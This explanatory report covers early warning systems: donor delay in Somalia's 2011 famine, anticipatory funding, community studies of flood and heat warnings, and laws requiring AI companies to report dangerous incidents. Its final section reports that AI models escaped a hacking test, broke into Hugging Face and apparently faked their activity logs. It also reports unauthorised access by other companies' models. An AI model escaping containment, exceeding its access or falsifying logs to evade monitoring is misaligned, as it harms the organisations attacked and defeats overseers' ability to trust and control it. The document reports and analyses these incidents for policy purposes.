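This is a strong argument against sending more food through WFP, but a weaker one against other kinds of aid. The International Committee of the Red Cross, Médecins Sans Frontières, the Somali Red Crescent and Islamic charities kept working, with some restrictions, in areas al-Shabaab controlled. DFAT concluded that Australia should have given a larger share of its spending to agencies that could reach those areas and to agencies that handed out cash, which received only about 2%.

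The response after July also suggests that money made a difference. Al-Shabaab still controlled the famine areas and the ban on WFP still stood, but agencies expanded quickly and, in Bailey's judgement, saved many lives. By then they had more money and were slightly less afraid of prosecution in the US. Donors were also late in Kenya and Ethiopia, which faced the same drought but were not under al-Shabaab's control. Earlier money would probably have saved many thousands of people in Somalia, though nowhere near all of the 258,000 who died. Earlier changes to US law might have saved as many.

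### Agreeing on the money in advance

The usual remedy is anticipatory action, which means delivering aid after a forecast but before the harm, normally with money that donors have already promised. In a year without a crisis, donors, agencies and forecasters agree on a trigger, such as a forecast of rain below a certain level, and on how much money it will release and what that money will buy. When a forecast meets the trigger, the payment goes out without officials having to risk their careers on the decision or ministers having to wait for news coverage.

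A drought develops slowly enough for agencies to set several triggers for action. Oxfam and Save the Children recommend starting with "no regrets" measures, which are cheap or useful even if the rains come, such as checking boreholes, storing supplies and signing contracts with money transfer companies. A later trigger might release money for commercial destocking, in which buyers take some of the herders' animals while they are still healthy. Herders get a decent price and can use the money to keep the rest of the herd alive. Food aid would come last, but agencies would start arranging transport well before anyone needed the food.

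Triggers still depend on politics, because somebody has to choose the threshold and provide the money. Seal and Bailey expect donor governments to resist a system that takes decisions away from them. After the famine, Somalia got a dashboard of warning indicators meant to trigger early action. *From early warning to early action in Somalia*, a study of the dashboard's use in the 2016–2017 drought, found that almost everyone valued it, but that its developers had trouble winning support and establishing who was accountable for acting on it.

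The approach has spread all the same. In 2025, agencies activated such plans 146 times in 54 countries and reached 9.6 million people, or about 66,000 per activation, according to Global Issues. That total counts people who received something but does not measure how much it helped them. Researchers have begun to test this by giving households cash before floods.

### How likely must a famine be?

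Anyone who sets a trigger has to decide how much certainty to ask for. The simplest answer is the cost-loss rule, which applies the rule for Bangladeshi households to a budget. C is now the cost of early aid, L the loss it would avert and p the probability of famine. A government that acts pays C whatever happens. A government that waits loses L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so on average it loses p × L. Acting is cheaper on average when

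C < p × L, or p > C / L.

Suppose early action costs $10 million and would avert a $50 million loss if a famine occurred. The threshold for acting is 10 / 50, or 20%, so the government should act on a forecast that gives a 30% chance of famine. Ten such decisions would cost $100 million and avert about $150 million in losses. But in about seven of the ten, there would be no famine and the money would look wasted, and an official who has to defend each decision separately might refuse them all.

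Bailey gives figures from a study for the British government. In Wajir, a district in Kenya, early action against a drought would cost about $85 million and an emergency response $257 million. In southern Ethiopia the figures are $209 million and $1,614 million. If early action made the emergency response unnecessary, it would be worth taking when the chance of an emergency was above 33% in Wajir and 13% in southern Ethiopia.

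Bailey concludes that donors could act mistakenly three times in Wajir, or eight times in southern Ethiopia, before spending as much as one emergency response would cost. This is a little generous, because donors would also have to pay for early action in the year of a real drought. With that included, they would break even with about two false alarms for each real crisis in Wajir and between six and seven in southern Ethiopia. Early action is also unlikely to replace the whole emergency response, which would reduce the number of false alarms that could be justified. But the figures leave out the value of the lives saved, which would increase that number, probably by a lot.

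The rule also explains why sensible officials wait too long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that funding a response to a famine that never came would do 8 units of damage to an official's career, while being one of many who paid late would do only 2. The official does better by acting only when (1 − p) × 8 is less than p × 2, or when p is above 80%. The public's threshold in the example above is only 20%. Better forecasts would help only by pushing the probability past 80% sooner, whereas changing what officials get blamed for would lower the threshold.

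L must include only the loss that the action would avert. If only 40% of the aid gets past armed groups and legal restrictions, the $50 million in the example falls to $20 million and the threshold rises from 20% to 50%. The case for early funding in Somalia was therefore weaker than it appeared from the warnings alone, and better access would have strengthened it.

The rule also leaves out the option of deciding later. If next month's rains will settle the matter and aid could still arrive in time, it can be better to wait, or to take only the cheap steps now. But agencies may keep waiting in the hope of good rains, as they did in 2011, until it is too late to act. The rule also does not rank crises, so it cannot help a donor with a fixed budget choose between several that pass their thresholds at once. Nor does it consider who bears the costs and losses. Taxpayers in rich countries bear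 C and Somali families bear most of L, so a donor that looks only at its own accounts may rationally do nothing.

FEWS NET's March 2011 warning described what would happen if the rains failed, so anyone applying the rule would also have needed the probability of failed rains to estimate p.

### The droughts since 2011

Somalia has had two long droughts since the famine, and both killed far fewer people.

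| Period | Estimated excess deaths | Area |
|---|---|---|
| October 2010 to April 2012 | 258,000 | South and central Somalia |
| 2017 to 2019 | 79,600 | All of Somalia |
| January 2022 to June 2024 | 71,100 | All of Somalia |

The two later figures come from *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024*, and they are fairly uncertain. LSHTM, UNICEF and WHO's *From insight to action* (2023) estimates 43,000 deaths in 2022 alone when compared with death rates in 2015–2016, but 24,200 when compared with more recent years. The age breakdown is even less certain. *Drought-attributable mortality* attributes 91% of the deaths since 2022 to children under five, while UNICEF's *New study estimates that 71,000 drought-related “excess” deaths may have occurred* (2025) gives about 40% for the same total.

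Even so, the response in 2022 was very probably better. The rains failed for six seasons in that drought, compared with two before the 2011 famine, yet UNICEF says the country narrowly avoided famine. Donors gave $2.38 billion in 2022. Mercy Corps' *Somalia* credits funding and early action with preventing the worst, though an aid agency is likely to favour that explanation. The annual total also doesn't show how much of the money came early.

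Somalia avoided famine in 2022, but tens of thousands of people still died. Most of the deaths were among people who spent many months in the two categories of hunger just below the worst. They far outnumbered the people in the small areas in the worst category. A trigger set at famine would have missed most of these deaths.

Humanitarian funding for Somalia has since fallen sharply, to $531 million in 2025, and stood at $160 million in May 2026, according to Citizen Digital's *Parts of Somalia face famine risk for first time since 2022* (2026). The United States froze nearly all its humanitarian aid to the country in January 2026, after accusing Somali officials of seizing food aid and destroying a warehouse. WFP used to feed about 2 million Somalis a month with American help. It now feeds 350,000, on half rations, according to Jeremy Konyndyk of Refugees International, quoted in NPR's *Whatever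 happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026).

The Trump administration's freeze on foreign aid also stopped the work of FEWS NET, the famine warning system, for six months in 2025. After resuming work, it warned in May 2026 that famine could "rapidly emerge" in parts of southern Somalia if the harvest failed. By August it had no new reports on Somalia, and its map showed the country as a grey outline. Konyndyk, a former senior US aid official, thinks the administration did not want its own monitors to document the damage from its cuts. The State Department replied that FEWS NET's coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost, and that reporting on Somalia would resume in September.

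Konyndyk's accusation is hard to prove, but a government that pays for the warnings and also decides on the aid has an obvious reason to prefer that no warnings are issued. Somalia still had some monitoring, because UN agencies, governments and charities also classify hunger jointly through the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). In September 2026, IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026) warned that displaced people around the city of Baidoa could face famine if El Niño brought severe floods. The floods had not come by November, and IPC withdrew the warning, but it projected that 5.3 million Somalis would still face crisis levels of hunger or worse until the end of the year.

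## Fifteen community studies, a field experiment and a study of cash aid

Donors had the money to act on the warnings about Somalia but gave much of it late. By contrast, many people who receive a flood or heat warning would protect themselves but can't afford to or can't understand the message. Researchers study these people in two main ways. They ask them what happened when a warning came and why they did or didn't act, or they compare people who got something extra, such as a warning from a local volunteer or a cash payment, with similar people who didn't.

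### How the Red Cross combined 15 studies

In 2023 and 2024 the Global Disaster Preparedness Centre, hosted by the Red Cross federation and the American Red Cross, supported 15 studies in 14 countries with British government money. Its synthesis, published in December 2025, groups them by the main reason people miss out on warnings.

| Main reason | Where the studies took place |
|---|---|
| Remote or hard-to-reach places | Bangladesh, Philippines, Albania, Namibia |
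| Poverty | Kenya, Malawi, Eswatini, Nigeria, fishing communities in India |
| Disability or illness | Vietnam, Nepal, Indonesia |
| Gender, ethnicity or other social exclusion | Women in India, Brazil, Ethiopia |

All 15 community studies came from the Centre's own grants programme, so they are not a representative sample of research on early warning. Nine came under the heading of whether people can get, understand and use warning messages, five under ways to improve this, and only one, in Malawi, under the resources people need to act. A synthesis of these studies was therefore likely to find more problems with messages than with resources.

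The reviewers marked the passages about local warning systems in each study, searched them for key terms, and then coded them by hand for details such as the hazard, the people affected, and what helped or hindered the warning. They concentrated on dissemination and response. After showing the first results to an advisory committee, they searched other English-language publications from the past ten years for promising examples to add. This is a reasonable way to collect ideas, but it tilts the added examples towards successes.

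The main finding on risk knowledge is that people judge a hazard by the ones they have lived through. Women in the Indian state of Odisha who had known only weaker cyclones saw little danger until a much worse one struck. Many communities also forecast from natural signs, such as the flowering of plants in Eswatini, but several groups said climate change had made these signs less reliable.

The studies covered monitoring only briefly, and few recorded which forecasts people would find useful. One study found that fishers in southwestern India decide when to go out by combining forecasts on their phones with their own knowledge of wind, waves and currents. The Centre recommends treating traditional and scientific forecasts as "equally legitimate". This may help people trust the combined forecast, but trust is useful only if the forecast is right, and some communities doubt their own traditional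 signs.

Word of mouth was the most common channel for spreading warnings, documented in eight studies. Loudspeakers and television each appeared in seven, radio and text messages in five, and phone apps in one. Warnings often arrived late in seven of the countries. Some people in Brazil and Nepal mistook official messages for spam.

In their findings on response, the studies describe people who knew about the danger but stayed because of what they would lose by leaving. Fishers in India went to sea against advice because they needed the day's income. In Namibia, evacuation drills stopped when the project money ran out. The Centre's charts show which studies mentioned each factor as a help or a hindrance, so readers can count them.

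| Factor | Studies that mention it, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Trust in the source of the warning | 15 |
| Simple language and accessible formats | 15 |
| Enough time to act | 13 |
| Willingness to act | 13 |
| Money, transport or other help | 12 |
| Knowing what to do | 11 |
| Community involvement in writing and spreading warnings | 11 |
| Community involvement in planning the response | 8 |

These counts measure how widespread a factor is but not how much it matters. For example, jargon might slightly annoy people in all 15 places, while a lack of transport might trap half the population in 12 of them.

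The Centre warns that its findings apply to the places studied, not to whole countries. It also found little research on LGBTQI+ people, age groups other than older people, or people in conflict zones. The lack of research on conflict zones is a serious gap, because much of the trouble in Somalia came from armed groups and the laws against dealing with them.

### No higher ground in Kisumu

Kolwa East is a flat, low-lying ward beside Lake Victoria, in Kenya's Kisumu County. In April and May 2024 the lake rose and water backed up into people's homes. *Factors Impeding Comprehension and Inclusion of Early Warning Messages in Kisumu County* (Obiero, Olaka and Mutune, 2024) is based on interviews a few weeks later with 16 people, including officials, village elders and Red Cross staff, and group discussions with 78 others. One of the four discussion groups was for women only, so that women would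 take an active part.

The national weather service had issued several warnings early in the year, and the Red Cross had sent a text saying that rainfall would be above normal and that people should move to higher ground. "Where is this higher ground?" asked one resident. The ward has no official evacuation centre. People shelter in schools and churches, but the schools are hard to use in term time, so neighbours whose houses are still dry take families in. The local sub-chief mentioned residents moving cows to higher ground, so some presumably exists nearby, but the warnings did not include its location.

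The messages also covered the whole county and gave no time or depth for the flood. Most were in English or Swahili, though some local radio stations broadcast in Dholuo, the local language. A blind man in one group said he relies on a relative to read him his texts in the evening, so he may not hear a morning warning until then. He had looked into the cost of an app that would read messages aloud.

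Some reasons for staying would be hard for outsiders to guess. Under Luo custom, a man should not sleep under the same roof as his mother-in-law or in the same room as his daughter, and a crowded shelter can force him to do both. Many men therefore send their families away and stay in the flooded house, where they can also guard against thieves. A few partitions or an extra room at the shelter might persuade some of them to leave.

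Poverty also affected preparation. Residents used to clear the drains before the rains in return for food, under a programme they considered very successful. Since the programme ended, they have spent that time looking for paid work.

Officials and residents disagreed about whether anyone had consulted the community. Officials said that residents had taken part in a disaster committee, but most of the study's participants had never heard of one. Obiero and colleagues found that officials were relying on climate change committees, which have a different role. This raises concerns about the UN's measures of early warning, because governments report their own local plans.

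The study doesn't show how many households received the text or how many left, and the 78 people in its discussion groups may not be typical of the ward. Even so, "move to higher ground" is poor advice for people who don't know of any higher ground.

### Daily heat warnings in Lagos and Akure

*Utilization of Heat Early Warning Resources Within Slum Communities in Nigeria* (Adegun, Morakinyo and Elias, 2024) describes a warning system that the researchers built themselves. They worked in Ebute-Ilaje, a lagoon settlement of more than 20,000 people in Lagos, and Sabo, a crowded district of the smaller city of Akure. They began with group discussions and a survey of 637 residents. In Akure, 53% knew about heat warnings and 38% had acted on one, compared with 27% and 24% in Lagos.

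The study reports that 36% of respondents across both cities knew about heat warnings, but its figures for each city give a combined share of about 42%, based on 364 respondents in Akure and 273 in Lagos. Either way, most respondents did not know that heat warnings existed.

The team combined the next day's forecast temperature and humidity into the Humidex, a Canadian index of how hot the air feels. Values above 39 indicate serious health risks. From 9 January to 16 February 2024, the team sent a daily text with the forecast and advice, such as drinking water, wearing light clothes and staying out of the midday sun. At least 175 people in Lagos and 151 in Akure received the texts, which came in English and either Yoruba or Hausa. The team also put up about two dozen posters in each place.

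Afterwards, they held five group discussions in Lagos and interviewed five residents in Akure. People were enthusiastic, and several said they now drank more water, washed before bed or rested in the shade. One woman said she felt much less nauseous in the heat. This is good evidence that people understood and liked the messages. The evidence that the messages improved anyone's health is weak, because the study had no similar slum without texts for comparison, nobody measured illness, and the residents were giving their opinions to the team that had sent the messages.

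The texts for Lagos announced "hot" conditions or worse on about 28 of the 38 days (74%), so they were closer to seasonal health advice than to warnings of unusual heat. One man in Akure considered blocking the texts because there were so many, but later decided they were useful. A labourer who took the whole day off each time would have lost about three quarters of his income. Some Akure residents said "the heat of the pocket" was worse than the heat of the weather.

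The advice also assumed that people had water. One resident of Akure followed it because "drinking water is not expensive", but another in Lagos objected that "What is missing is water". Neither slum has piped drinking water, and people depend on vendors, wells and a few boreholes. The Global Disaster Preparedness Centre, summarising the study in *Reaching the Last Mile Webinar4 Recap* (2026), notes that advice to drink or cool down means little where people cannot afford water and electricity.

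### Deaf people in Vietnam

Some people never receive warnings in a form they can use. Rohman (2024), in *Breaking the Circuit of Information Poverty*, interviewed Deaf and hard-of-hearing people in Vietnam and held group discussions with them and their organisations. Many warning systems rely on sirens, loudspeakers and other sounds, and give no visual signal.

Replacing the loudspeaker with a text message would solve only part of the problem, because Rohman found that warnings also use complex language that many Deaf people don't understand. Someone whose first language is a sign language may read the national language as a second one, and meteorological terms are hard even for fluent readers. Short texts with pictures, or a video in sign language, would probably work better.

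Many Deaf people therefore depend on others to tell them what is happening. This can work well in a family, but it fails if the hearing person is out or forgets. Some Deaf people get round this, for example by producing their own material with hearing people they trust. Hearing officials probably could not make good sign-language warnings without Deaf people's help, so this is one of the clearest cases for involving the people at risk.

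The problem extends well beyond Vietnam. Only 11% of the more than 6,000 disabled people in a 2023 UN survey had information about disaster risks and warnings in a format they could use, according to *Reaching the Last Mile Webinar1 Recap* (2026), also from the Global Disaster Preparedness Centre. The other 89% includes people with partial access and people whose access was unknown.

### Flood volunteers in Bihar

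Interviews can reveal why people did not act, but researchers have to estimate what would have happened without a new kind of warning to find out how much difference it makes. The economists Maulik Jagnani and Rohini Pande used a lottery to do this in Bihar, a flood-prone state in India. In *Including vulnerable communities in extreme weather early warning systems*, they argue that forecasts of yearly river floods are becoming more accurate but often do not reach the people who need them most.

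Google began sending flood warnings to Android phones in 2018. According to IDinsight's *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes in Bihar*, few people own the smartphones needed to receive them, so in 2021 Google and Yuganter, a local charity, started a village-based scheme. An earlier pilot by Jagnani and Pande, registered in 2019, had sent Google's alerts by WhatsApp and text message to the heads of randomly chosen village councils in six districts, partly to see whether local government could spread the warnings further.

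The main trial uses volunteers to spread flood warnings. *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool* (Jagnani and Pande, 2025) describes them as local people with Android phones and training in how to reach their communities. According to J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India*, the trial covers 319 councils in twelve districts, and each council is responsible for two to five villages. A lottery decides which councils' areas get the extra warnings. The outcomes include how households prepare for and respond to floods, and their income, illness and deaths afterwards.

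The effect of the scheme is a simple difference:

effect = average outcome in areas with the scheme − average outcome in areas without it

Because chance decides which councils get the scheme, the two groups should be similar on average in wealth, trust in officials, distance to dry land and other ways that nobody has measured. The Nigerian study had no such comparison. It also makes sense to draw lots between councils rather than households, because if a volunteer warned only half the houses in a village, the other half would soon hear the news and the difference between them would shrink.

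The drawback is that neighbours resemble one another, so interviewing many people in one place adds less information than it seems to. Statisticians divide the number of interviews by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of households interviewed in each area and ρ is how alike they are, from 0 to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team interviews 20 households in each of the 319 areas and that ρ is 0.1. The divisor is 2.9, so the 6,380 interviews are worth about 2,200 independent ones. Areas that do not flood that year add little. Deaths are also rare in any one village, which makes it much easier for the trial to detect a change in evacuation or illness than in mortality.

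If more people leave in the areas with volunteers, there are at least two possible explanations. The volunteers may reach more people, or people may take a warning more seriously from someone they know. Suppose that without volunteers 30% of households hear a warning and 20% of those leave, so 6% of all households leave. If volunteers double the number who hear it and nothing else changes, 12% leave. If the share of hearers who leave also rises from 20% to 30%, the total is 18%. The researchers can tell these cases apart by asking households whether they heard the warning, whether they believed it and what they did.

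### Cash before a flood in Bangladesh

Better messengers can't help a family that believes the warning but can't afford a boat. In the Malawian study, 70% of surveyed households said that financial support would help them prepare their homes and evacuate. Few people would say otherwise, so it is more useful to look at what happens when households receive money.

*Anticipatory cash transfers in climate disaster response* (Pople, Hill, Dercon and colleagues, 2021) studies cash sent before the 2020 floods in Bangladesh. The Global Disaster Preparedness Centre cites it as evidence that cash before a flood increases evacuation. It also cites a later study in Bangladesh, by Gros and colleagues, as evidence that such payments reduce livestock losses, and a World Food Programme review as evidence that they improve food security. The Centre's synthesis doesn't give the size of any of these effects,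 so readers can't use it to compare the value of cash with that of better messages.

The result for livestock is plausible, because worry about cattle kept many Bangladeshi families at home before Cyclone Sidr. The result for evacuation is a little harder to explain, because the payment does not make leaving any cheaper if a family receives it whether or not it leaves. But a family that already wanted to go may be able to pay for transport and food with the money, and a family that can replace a day's lost wages has less reason to stay and work.

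Pople and colleagues compared households that received the cash with similar households that missed the payment for administrative reasons. Nobody assigned the cash at random, so the study is not an experiment like the one in Bihar. An aid agency that has only a few days before a flood may not be able to hold a lottery. How reliable the comparison is depends on why households missed the payment. Suppose 20% of recipients go a day without food during the flood, compared with 30% of the others. If the others missed out because of a random clerical error, the cash probably explains the ten-point gap. If they missed out because they had no phone to receive it, they were probably poorer from the start, and some of the gap would have existed anyway. Comparing the two groups' incomes and assets before the flood helps, but it can't rule out differences that nobody recorded.

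Even a perfect comparison with people who got nothing would show that cash helps, which few people doubt, but not that it helps more before a flood than after it. Testing the effect of timing would require a third group that receives the same amount a few weeks later. Timing matters to donors because early payments sometimes go to people whom the flood then misses. The payment may also act as a warning, since a family that suddenly receives flood money has good reason to think a flood is coming.

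### Is engagement the strongest predictor of action?

The Centre's first key message is that involving communities in developing a warning system is "the strongest predictor" of whether people will trust, understand and act on warnings. The evidence doesn't support such a strong claim. Testing it would require measuring involvement and action in the same way across many communities, and showing that involvement predicts action better than money, lead time or earlier experience does. The Centre coded the text of 15 studies that differed in hazard and method, and describes no statistical test. At least one other factor appears more often in the studies than involvement does.

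The synthesis also has few well-documented cases of communities that had a real say. One of its main examples is Bangladesh's cyclone volunteers, but shelters, brick houses and the paths of the storms also helped to reduce deaths there. Capable leaders may also make a village better at both attending meetings and evacuating, without one causing the other.

The survey after Cyclone Sidr at least compared several factors, and trust had the strongest link with evacuation. Involving people may well increase their trust, but the survey did not measure involvement.

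There is good evidence for the more modest claim that talking to people at risk reveals faults that designers would otherwise miss. The advice about higher ground in Kisumu and the rules about mothers-in-law are both examples. But finding a fault doesn't fix it. If Kolwa East's residents had helped to write the text message, it might have named a school instead of "higher ground", but the ward would still have needed somewhere to put people in term time.

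The Bihar trial and the Bangladesh cash study don't settle the matter either. The volunteers in Bihar are local, but the forecasts they pass on come from Google, so the trial tests local delivery of warnings more than local design. The cash in Bangladesh requires no participation. If it increases evacuation, as the Centre accepts, people sometimes act because they have money rather than because anyone consulted them.

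A direct test would randomly divide villages into four groups that all receive the same forecasts. One group would help design its warnings, one would receive cash, one would do both, and one would do neither. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everybody hears the warning, that helping to design it raises the share of people who believe it from 50% to 75%, and that cash raises the share of believers who can act from 40% to 80%.

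| Share of people who act (invented) | No cash | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary warnings | 20% | 40% |
| Warnings designed with residents | 30% | 60% |

Here cash has a larger effect than joint design, and joint design adds twice as many percentage points when people also have cash. If nearly everyone could already afford to leave but few believed the warning, joint design would have the larger effect. The strongest predictor therefore probably differs from place to place. In Kisumu it may be whether there is a shelter, and for Deaf people in Vietnam it may be whether the warning is in a form they can understand.

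## Laws that require AI companies to report dangerous incidents

A flood agency can put its own gauge in a river, but governments find it much harder to measure the dangers of an AI model because most of the evidence is inside the company that built it. Voluntary reporting has been patchy. *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a survey of company commitments by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found no information on any framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind.

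California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American law to require AI companies to report dangerous incidents. Companies must send these reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. The law covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Companies don't have to report incidents involving models below that threshold, however capable the models are. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law's main rules apply to five to eight companies.

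### What California companies must report

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident".

| Critical safety incident | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or steals them | Yes, death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Yes |
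| The developer loses control of a model | Yes, death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour | No, but it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

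Deception is therefore the only incident that a company must report before it causes harm. Reports of other incidents aren't required until harm has occurred, which is usually too late for an early warning. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators narrowed earlier drafts to address opponents' concerns, limiting some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. They also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

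A company must report an incident to the emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or another public safety agency, within 24 hours. This 24-hour rule is the closest the law comes to requiring a warning, but it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. On a literal reading, a company that has lost control of a model and expects it to injure someone tomorrow has no duty under this rule until someone is injured, unless the model has also deceived the company.

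Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must also send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. They could be more useful for early warning than the incident reports, because they describe dangers that haven't yet caused harm. Their usefulness depends on what companies include, since the law requires only a summary of each assessment.

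Fines can reach $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for them. They apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier company must report incidents but faces no fine if it doesn't. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum is 0.2% of that revenue. If the company thought it had a one in five chance of being caught hiding an incident, its expected fine would be at most $200,000, and bad publicity from reporting could easily cost more.

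Employees may be a better source of early warning than the formal reports. The law protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has been hurt yet. But the legislature removed contractors from this protection, and the protection doesn't cover warning the people in danger.

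### Where a report goes

The emergency office's web page for the law, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a confidential portal that companies and the public can both use. A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law doesn't require a report to identify who else might be exposed or how they could protect themselves.

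The office must review reports from companies and may review reports from the public. The office or the attorney general may pass these reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. CalMatters (2025) notes that even these recipients may get redacted versions. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries about internal use. All of these documents are exempt from public records requests.

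From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. If it reviews an incident just after finishing a summary, nearly a year could pass before the next summary includes it. Anonymising the details will also be difficult because the law covers so few companies. If there has been only one incident, officials may have to leave out almost all the useful details.

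The reporting section of California's state code, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, doesn't require the office to warn people at risk, investigate an incident or stop one. The exemption from records requests doesn't obviously prevent the office from issuing a warning, and an emergency agency presumably would issue one if many lives were at stake. But officials in Valencia waited too long to alert the public even though they had a clear power to do so, and California's law doesn't mention alerts.

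This makes more sense as a way to inform lawmakers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put the law into practice, describes its purpose as generating evidence for future policy, because acting too early could entrench bad rules and waiting too long could leave people unprotected. That approach goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill. It is a sensible way to prepare future laws, but it won't help a hospital during an attack.

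### The first year

The law's first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a hacking evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told state legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public learned about it because the two companies chose to disclose it.

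California's AI law excludes deception during a test designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly when it says that it covers the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Later in August, outside investigators reported that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring. The office could still decide that this did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe on the scale the law describes, but that judgement is difficult, and Snow gave the office's answer before the investigators had published.

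According to Mission Local, the law didn't cover later disclosures of unauthorised access by models from Anthropic and Meta either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. The office hasn't published a count of reports, so outsiders can't tell whether companies have had no incidents to report or have failed to report them. The first annual summary may make this clear.

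The attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating the OpenAI incident. A large developer must also follow its own published safety framework, so Bonta may not need to show that OpenAI failed to report an incident. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had already accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February (Fortune, 2026).

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, including conduct that *could* break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The word "could" might bring in reports of near misses, but the proposal covers little besides hacking.

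In November, Governor Gavin Newsom's office recommended wider incident reporting, independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The main recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) do not include a duty to warn exposed people, and they are not yet law. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

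### Deadlines in Europe and New York

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

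The Act leaves the exact deadlines to a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A breach can spread to other victims while the company writes its report, which is a reason to allow less time for a breach than for a death.

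New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred, a fifth of the time California allows. New York is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

| | California | European Union | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 72 hours |
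| Who receives the report | Emergency office; police or another authority in urgent cases | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | State government |
| Duty to warn those exposed | None | None | None |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Enacted, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

KQED reported that the Hugging Face intruders carried out more than 17,000 actions within hours. Even New York's deadline would have been far too slow to help the company during the attack. Faster reports could still protect other possible victims, but only if somebody passed the reports on to them.

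Illinois has a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress could pass a law overriding all these state laws, and SB 53 includes a clause accepting this, but it has not done so. Mission Local reported in September that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law, and in November Newsom was still criticising the federal government for its lack of oversight. Brookings describes a federal executive order that aims to penalise states for regulating AI. The order may discourage other states from doing so, but it can't repeal a state's law.

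### Does the EU law cover a test?

The Commission has had the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly sales. For a company with sales of $500 million, that would be $15 million, fifteen times the Californian maximum for one violation. The Next Web reported that the unit responsible had only 36 people.

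Commission officials were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' hacking two days before those powers began, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. An official quoted in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* said that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public.

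The companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, from Euronews). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's requests to AI providers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported, in a story Reuters also carried, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the decision could be delayed until January. Officially, the Commission says only that it has sent requests and is assessing the replies.

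The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act doesn't apply. According to MLex (2026), the Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawmakers and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers a model that escapes from a closed test and attacks a real company. It would if the developer's intention decides the matter, because the developer meant to keep the test in the laboratory, but not if what matters is where the model acted.

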